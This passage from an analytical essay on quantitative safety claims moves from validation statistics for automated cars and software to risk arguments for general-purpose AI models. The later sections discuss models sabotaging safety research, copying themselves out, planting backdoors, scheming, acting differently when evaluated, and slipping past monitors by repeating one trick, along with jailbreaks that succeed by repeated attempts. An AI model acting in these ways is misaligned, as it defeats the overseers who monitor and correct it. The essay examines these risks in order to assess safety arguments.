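| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 5,000 (sign detector) | 14,978 | 23,024 |
| 1 in 2 million (BMW's blocked lane) | 6.0 million | 9.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

A system has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. At 95 percent confidence, a system three times better than required fails 63 percent of the time, and one ten times better still fails 26 percent of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the system exceeds its limit.

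### Validation targets under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptance criterion from a validation target, which is the test result that would show that the system meets the criterion. Betschinske and colleagues set out the standard's example for automatic emergency braking, in which the target is a distance to drive without any unneeded braking:

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

A_H is the acceptable rate per kilometer. If the system may brake wrongly at most once in 3 million kilometers, it has to drive about 9 million kilometers without wrongly braking to show this with 95 percent confidence, or about 14 million for 99 percent.

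The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67 percent, and that 99 percent would require 4.6 times the distance. Those figures don't quite agree, because 99 percent requires 4.6 times the distance needed for 63 percent, not 67 percent. At 63 percent, the required distance is the 3 million kilometers in the criterion, and a system exactly at the limit would pass 37 percent of the time. A reviewer told only that the system met its validation target can't tell whether a system at the limit would have had a 37 percent or a 1 percent chance of passing.

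A system that brakes wrongly during the test fails, and the developers must not keep driving until the average looks acceptable. They may have to modify the system and start a new test. Suppose a system is exactly at its limit and the test is meant to pass it 5 percent of the time. If the developers respond to a first wrong braking by extending the drive to the distance required by a test that allows one such event, the chance of passing rises to 7.6 percent. A second extension of this kind raises it to 9.4 percent. If they instead restart the test without really improving the system, ten attempts give a 40 percent chance of passing at least once, so the reviewer should ask for the results of every test the developers began.

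Betschinske and colleagues examine several ways to reduce the distance, including counting a more frequent event that comes before the dangerous one. An emergency braking system brakes wrongly only after falsely predicting a collision. If at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, the limit of one wrong braking in 3 million kilometers becomes one false prediction in 30,000 kilometers, which takes only 90,000 kilometers to check. But supporting the figure of one in 100 takes 299 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one every 30,000 kilometers, collecting them would take 9 million kilometers, as much as the direct test. Recordings from an older system could supply them faster, but only if its false predictions are of the same kind as the new system's. Betschinske and colleagues regard showing this as an open problem.

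Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often a car will collide. Engineers measure how close the car came to a collision in many encounters, fit a curve to the most critical ones and extend it to actual collisions. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, this method gave results consistent with accident statistics and needed much less driving than a failure-free test, but the results depended heavily on how the engineers measured closeness. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no alternative can fully replace driving on real roads.

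### The approval trap

BMW uses "approval trap" for the problem of building an automated car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving it. For a reasonably safe car, this proof would take a substantial fleet many years, so BMW combines estimates for separate components instead.

The problem predates automated cars. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software because the testing would take far too long. They rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, for the same reason. Habli and colleagues cite 114,155 years, or a billion hours, for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing that rate with 95 percent confidence would require a test three times as long with no failures.

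Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

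*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the standard's strictest integrity level, but that another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, merely following a standard may make them miss opportunities to reduce risk. The table of failure-free trials supports a similar distinction between a limit of one missed sign in 5,000, which is feasible to test directly, and one of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is not. Mistakes in the linking function or the independence assumptions matter most for numbers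 that nobody can test directly, because the reviewer has to rely on the structure of the argument.

### What driverless mileage can settle

Cars that already drive without a human provide direct evidence about the whole vehicle, and what that evidence can settle depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million hours, which is 250 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. In this table, the human rates for severe and fatal injuries are BMW's illustrative figures, and the rate for light injuries is invented:

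| Harm | Human rate per hour | Events expected in 10 million hours at that rate | Hours without an event needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury or worse | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 600,000 |
| Severe injury or worse | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 | 20 million |
| Death | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 300 million |

This fleet's record can settle the question for injuries as a whole, but not for deaths. If it had 25 injury crashes instead of the expected 50, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 35, still well below the human figure. Even with no deaths, the record would show only that the death rate is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 30 times the human rate. A fleet with half the human death rate would typically have to drive about 1.2 billion hours to show that it was safer than human drivers, and about six people would die in that time.

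A fleet with half the injury rate of human drivers may not have half the death rate, because an automated car might avoid most low-speed collisions but occasionally fail to react at high speed. Inferring deaths from injuries therefore requires evidence about the ratio between them. The record also covers only the roads where the fleet has driven, and much of it may come from older software. The human rate has to come from similar roads and count injuries in the same way.

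For a claim about perception alone, the whole fleet's record is conservative if it includes every crash, because misperception causes only some of them. It may be less useful than component tests, since it doesn't show which part to improve.

### Monitoring in use

A number that was right at release can become wrong. Pai points out that the sign detector's miss rate may change as the images it receives change, so the failure probability applies only while those images remain similar. BMW adds that automated cars may themselves change the traffic around them, and that developers may have overlooked a hazard.

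Monitoring works best when the limit is high enough for failures to occur regularly. If 200 aircraft each make two flights a day and pass two signs per flight, they pass 24,000 signs in 30 days, and a detector exactly at its limit would miss about five. If the airline investigates whenever there are ten or more misses in 30 days, such a detector will cause a false alarm in about 2.5 percent of these periods. If the failure rate triples, the airline has a 91 percent chance of detecting the change within 30 days. But someone has to notice the missing warnings, for example by comparing the aircraft's route with a map of the airport's signs.

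This doesn't work for deaths, because a fleet could become several times more dangerous long before the count showed it. Developers therefore need to monitor events that happen more often. BMW has a team that analyzes every emergency stopping maneuver by a car in the fleet. If these events cluster unexpectedly in one area, BMW uses set criteria to decide when to shut the system down there. BMW reports that its system is operating within expected norms, but gives no figures.

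Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which safety assessments were badly wrong. They recommend releasing a new system in small numbers at first and monitoring near misses as well as accidents. A small fleet produces evidence slowly, but it exposes fewer people if the safety case is wrong. They also suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Reviewers now have to decide how much to doubt a new claim largely by judgment, and that record would give them better figures to use.

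If the top-level number is an estimate, developers should recalculate it from new data even when the change is unwelcome. If it is a target, they need to decide in advance which results would make them restrict or withdraw the system.

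## Numerical top-level claims for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can write a poem, debug a program or explain a chemical reaction. Its developers can't list the situations it will meet, as a carmaker can for a car driving in a motorway traffic jam. They also worry most about catastrophes that have not happened yet, such as a vast cyberattack planned with the model's help. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies, and Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for similar conclusions. Most of the top-level claims in these documents are in words rather than numbers.

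### What developers claim

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. Its top-level claim, which Barrett and colleagues quote, is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two supporting subclaims are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

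The top-level claim allows some risk, but both subclaims allow none, which in numerical terms is a bound of zero. A developer whose model helps attackers very slightly can't use the template, even if most people would accept the extra risk. This is because the template is an inability argument, which relies on the model being incapable of the harm. Once a model can give attackers some help, its developer needs an argument about safeguards, which are never perfect, and has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

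Barrett and colleagues sketch a numerical alternative in which a developer claims that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than X billion dollars of damage, or Y deaths, is at most Z percent. They do not give values for X, Y or Z. They point out that a developer could be more confident in such a claim than in a claim of no risk at all.

Anthropic's claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, are also expressed in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model's own actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment very low in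 February 2026 but raised it to "low" in August. A reader can't tell from these labels whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Numbers are common in claims below the top level. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give typical examples, such as a model that refuses 94 percent of the harmful requests in a public test. A claim that a model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure" has far more serious consequences, but outsiders can seldom trace how a developer reached it. Without a function linking refusal rate to risk, the 94 percent figure supports neither "low risk" nor "high risk". Salay and colleagues set out to close the same kind of gap for cars.

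### From a risk tolerance to a capability threshold

To use the target reading, someone has to choose a risk tolerance and turn it into requirements on the model and its safeguards. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 percent chance per year that its model's help leads to a cyberattack causing over a billion dollars of damage. It reserves 0.2 percent as a residual term for routes to such an attack that nobody has listed, leaving 0.8 percent. If N groups would try each year, the budget has to satisfy

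$$N \times b \times u \le 0.008$$

Here u is the amount by which the model's full help raises a group's chance of success, and b is the share of groups that get past the safeguards. With 50 groups, the product of b and u can be at most 0.00016. (All these figures are invented.)

| How much the model raises a group's chance of success | Share of groups the safeguards must stop | Test teams that must all fail, for 95 percent confidence |
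|---|---|---|
| 0.016 percentage points | None | None |
| 0.1 points | 84% | 18 |
| 0.4 points | 96% | 74 |
| 2 points | 99.2% | 373 |

The first row is a capability threshold, because a model below it needs no safeguards against this harm. The other rows are safeguard requirements, which become stricter as the model becomes more capable. The last column applies if the developer hires teams to attack the safeguards and these teams are as skilled and varied as real attackers.

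The threshold is too low to test directly. Showing that groups with the model's help succeed less than 0.016 percent of the time would take nearly 19,000 realistic simulated attacks with no successes. Developers instead measure something easier, such as which hacking exercises the model can complete, and experts judge what the score implies about real attacks. Even if the arithmetic used to derive the threshold is exact, whether the model meets it still depends on that judgment.

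*Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares the capability levels in developers' safety policies to the integrity levels used for conventional software. Both determine which protections a system needs. But industry standards usually support integrity levels, while developers set capability levels themselves under voluntary commitments. Barrett and colleagues likewise point out that without an equivalent of the car and aviation standards, each developer must decide how much assurance is enough. Levy and Perl's proposal for a public risk budget would give that decision to a regulator.

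Anthropic does use one numerical threshold, which is reached when AI makes its research progress twice as fast as it would be without AI. The concern is that automated research could make models dangerous faster than anyone can prepare for. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

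A best estimate of 1.97 is below the limit, but any reasonable upper estimate is above it, so Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best guess but not as a conservative claim. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is more useful if it goes off when the upper estimate reaches the limit, because a false alarm does much less harm here than a late one.

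### Estimating the risk from a chain of steps

An upper estimate of the cyber risk can use the same formula, with a bound on each factor in place of a budget. Here is the invented example again, with a best estimate and a 95 percent upper limit for each factor:

| Factor | Best estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try in a year | 50 | 200 |
| Rise in each group's chance of success | 0.4 points | 2 points |
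| Share of groups that get past the safeguards | 4% | 20% |
| **Expected attacks per year** | **0.008** | **0.8** |

The best estimate is one attack in 125 years, and the upper estimate is one in 15 months. If the errors in the three factors are independent and follow a bell curve on a log scale, a lower upper estimate of about 0.12 attacks per year (one in eight years) is enough for 95 percent confidence, but it is still 14 times the budget.

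The margin in the lidar case study was even wider, but engineers could shrink it by testing more frames. Here, more tests would narrow the range for the safeguards but reveal little about how many groups will try.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a structure very like this one, with words in place of the numbers. Anthropic considers eight pathways to a catastrophe, including a model that sabotages safety research, copies itself to outside computers or hides a backdoor in code for a later model to use. It divides the risk from these pathways according to the type of misalignment and breaks each type into factors. In outline, its ratings are:

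| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Chance that it would lead to catastrophe if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in nearly all situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in certain situations | Low (covers both of the first two factors) | – | Low |

The three products add up to the risk from the listed pathways. A separate claim, that "threat modeling is sufficient", stands in for a residual term for unlisted pathways. Little supports it except that Anthropic's staff thought hard about what could go wrong. Another claim covers misalignment that someone creates deliberately.

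Two readers can agree with every rating in the table and still reach very different totals. Suppose one takes "very low" to mean 0.1 percent, "low" 1 percent and "somewhat low" 30 percent, while the other takes them to mean 1, 10 and 50 percent. If both set "high" and the missing rating to 100 percent, the first reader's total is 0.05 percent and the second's is 2.5 percent, 50 times as high. They would also set different priorities, because unknown misalignment in nearly all situations makes up 60 percent of the first reader's total but 20 percent of the second's.

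### What is harder than in driving

Repeated chances to detect a stopped car made the lidar system safer because the car does not try to avoid detection. Repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards help the attacker, who keeps trying until something works. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses 99 percent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of getting through. That person can also publish the prompt that worked, so the next attacker needs only one attempt. The 1 percent rate was correct for the test prompts, but it may not hold for the prompts attackers choose.

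The model may also behave differently during a test than in deployment, and a larger test would not correct for this. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models can tell when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior.

Exposure is uncertain too. Carmakers can measure how often a car meets a pedestrian, and the figure changes slowly. The number of people who would use a model for an attack depends on what it and rival models can do, and on who has heard about it. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, and that a company building a service on someone else's model may not be told when the model changes. Carmakers also have to repeat parts of their argument when a detector changes, but they know when this happens because they retrain it themselves.

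A safeguard also protects only the conversations it covers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months. Contractors are probably much less dangerous than anonymous users, so this doesn't show that anyone came close to building a weapon. But even a small gap in coverage can greatly increase the share of dangerous requests that get through. If a filter stops 99 percent of the dangerous requests it checks, and 1 percent of all dangerous requests bypass it, that share roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 percent. Kläs and colleagues accounted for this kind of gap in their stop-sign formula by including the probability that the car is outside its intended conditions.

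The most serious difficulty is that one cause can defeat several safeguards. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts to cause harm, that many would happen where the company monitors its models, and that the company would detect at least one and respond. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of happening in a monitored place, and the monitors catch 80 percent of the attempts made there. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 20 escape detection is about 1 in 27,000. If the model uses the same trick in the same place every time, so that the monitors catch either every attempt or none, the probability is 60 percent.

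The evidence has the same problem. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, unknown misalignment in nearly all situations is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the nature of the training process, and tests of the finished model. Individually, these show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to support a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they are independent.

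Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent chance that the misalignment exists, and each line of evidence would look reassuring 30 percent of the time even if it did. With four independent lines, the chance falls to about 0.09 percent. But if a model that is good at hiding its aims would make all four look reassuring together, the chance falls only to 3.2 percent, which is 36 times higher. Much of the case therefore depends on Anthropic's separate claim that its models are unlikely to be able to hide their aims this well, and Anthropic lists the possibility that they can as a limitation.

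Frequencies can't settle most of these questions, so developers have to rely on expert judgment. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, argues that nobody, including experts, can confidently bound the risk even over a few months, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster. If that is right, an estimate for this year's models can't support a target that covers next year's.

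### Why use numbers anyway

Developers who release a model have already judged its risk to be below some level, whether or not they write that level down. If they only call the risk "low", the reader has to guess the level. A figure such as 0.05 percent may be badly wrong, but a critic can dispute it and propose another.

By estimating each factor numerically, an author can also discover that an argument can't work, a problem they could miss if they only called each factor "low". In the cyber example, the upper estimate is 0.8 attacks per year and the budget is 0.008. Even if the upper limit on the share of groups that get past the safeguards fell from 20 percent to 1 percent, the estimate would be 0.04, still five times the budget. The developer would have to restrict access, withhold some capabilities or find better evidence about the attackers.

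Developers and outsiders can check some of the inputs long before a catastrophe happens. A developer might predict that 4 percent of the teams it hires to attack its safeguards will get past them, then count how many do. Over several releases, outsiders could see whether the developer's predictions were usually too optimistic, which they couldn't do if the developer had only described the rate as "somewhat low".

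Barrett and colleagues found that quantifying their confidence was very hard, but that trying to do so improved the safety case. Once a guess enters a formula, it can be mistaken for a measurement. Authors can make this less likely by giving a range for every input based on judgment and naming who made the judgment. Fixing the tolerance in advance matters even more than it does for cars, because these inputs are much easier than test results to adjust until the total falls within the tolerance.

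Cotra thinks companies' claims about the loss of human control over AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that it is premature to discuss auditing them. Cotra would instead have outside investigators produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. This is a good objection to an elaborate calculation made entirely of guesses, but a rough calculation can still help investigators choose what to study, since it shows which unknown contributes most to the range of the estimate.

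### METR's check of "low"

METR's reviews of Anthropic's documents are examples of outside checks on verbal claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

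Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

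The reason a model is safe matters as much as its risk rating, because it should affect how soon Anthropic repeats the assessment. If training gave the model good aims, a similar training process offers some reassurance about the next model, but if the model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm, that reassurance disappears as models improve. In Anthropic's table, the first explanation depends on the chance that misalignment exists and the second on the chance that it would lead to catastrophe. A one-word rating of the total risk doesn't show which explanation applies.

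METR judged other claims similarly. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted a rating of "very low but not negligible" but questioned the reasoning behind it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

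METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. By the standards of a safety case, the argument therefore failed, even though METR thought its conclusion was true. A developer should fix such an argument before reusing it, because the later evidence was about one model.

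A reader can't fully check METR's judgment either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the reasons for them. For research papers that rely on evidence readers can't see, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a claim may stand with qualifications if confidential reviewers can examine the evidence. If no outsider can, the claim may appear as background but not as a justification for releasing a model.

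### The safety engineers' critique

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by a group at York, argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. Its main objection is that AI safety cases usually come after development and argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing alarming. Aircraft makers test too, but their argument rests largely on decisions they made throughout the design, such as which failures an engine has to withstand. The comparison is limited because aircraft engineers know in advance what each part does, and AI developers often don't. It is still a strong argument for setting a target early, because a limit set before training can affect what data a developer uses, while an estimate made afterwards can only affect what the developer does with the finished model.

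The group also finds that the arguments are almost entirely qualitative, and that deriving detailed safety requirements is one of the hardest problems because AI has no established standards to start from. It objects to counting only catastrophes as hazards. One earlier proposal set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and the group asks whether a model with badly specified goals becomes hazardous only when it reaches that threshold. AI developers could instead set a separate limit for each class of harm, as Warg and colleagues do for driving, and they would have far more data on the lesser harms than on catastrophes.

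The group sees a different difficulty with the worst outcomes. If risk is probability times severity and the severity of human extinction is infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. The group recommends reducing such risks as far as reasonably practicable, which sets no upper limit on the remaining risk. A direct limit on the probability of the outcome would set an upper limit without putting any value on its severity.

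The group expects many quantitative methods to struggle with general-purpose models, and the top-level goal in its own example has no number. The goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which is as absolute as the subclaims in the cyber template. The group cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an example of risk reduction. That work cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and the group suggests that a developer might accept the remaining risk. But the 1 percent is a share of test scenarios, not a probability of catastrophe, and the scenarios may be far more or far less tempting than real use. If a model met a million equally tempting situations in a year, it would scheme in up to 10,000 of them. Before accepting that, a developer would need to know how often such situations arise and how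 often scheming in them leads to serious harm.
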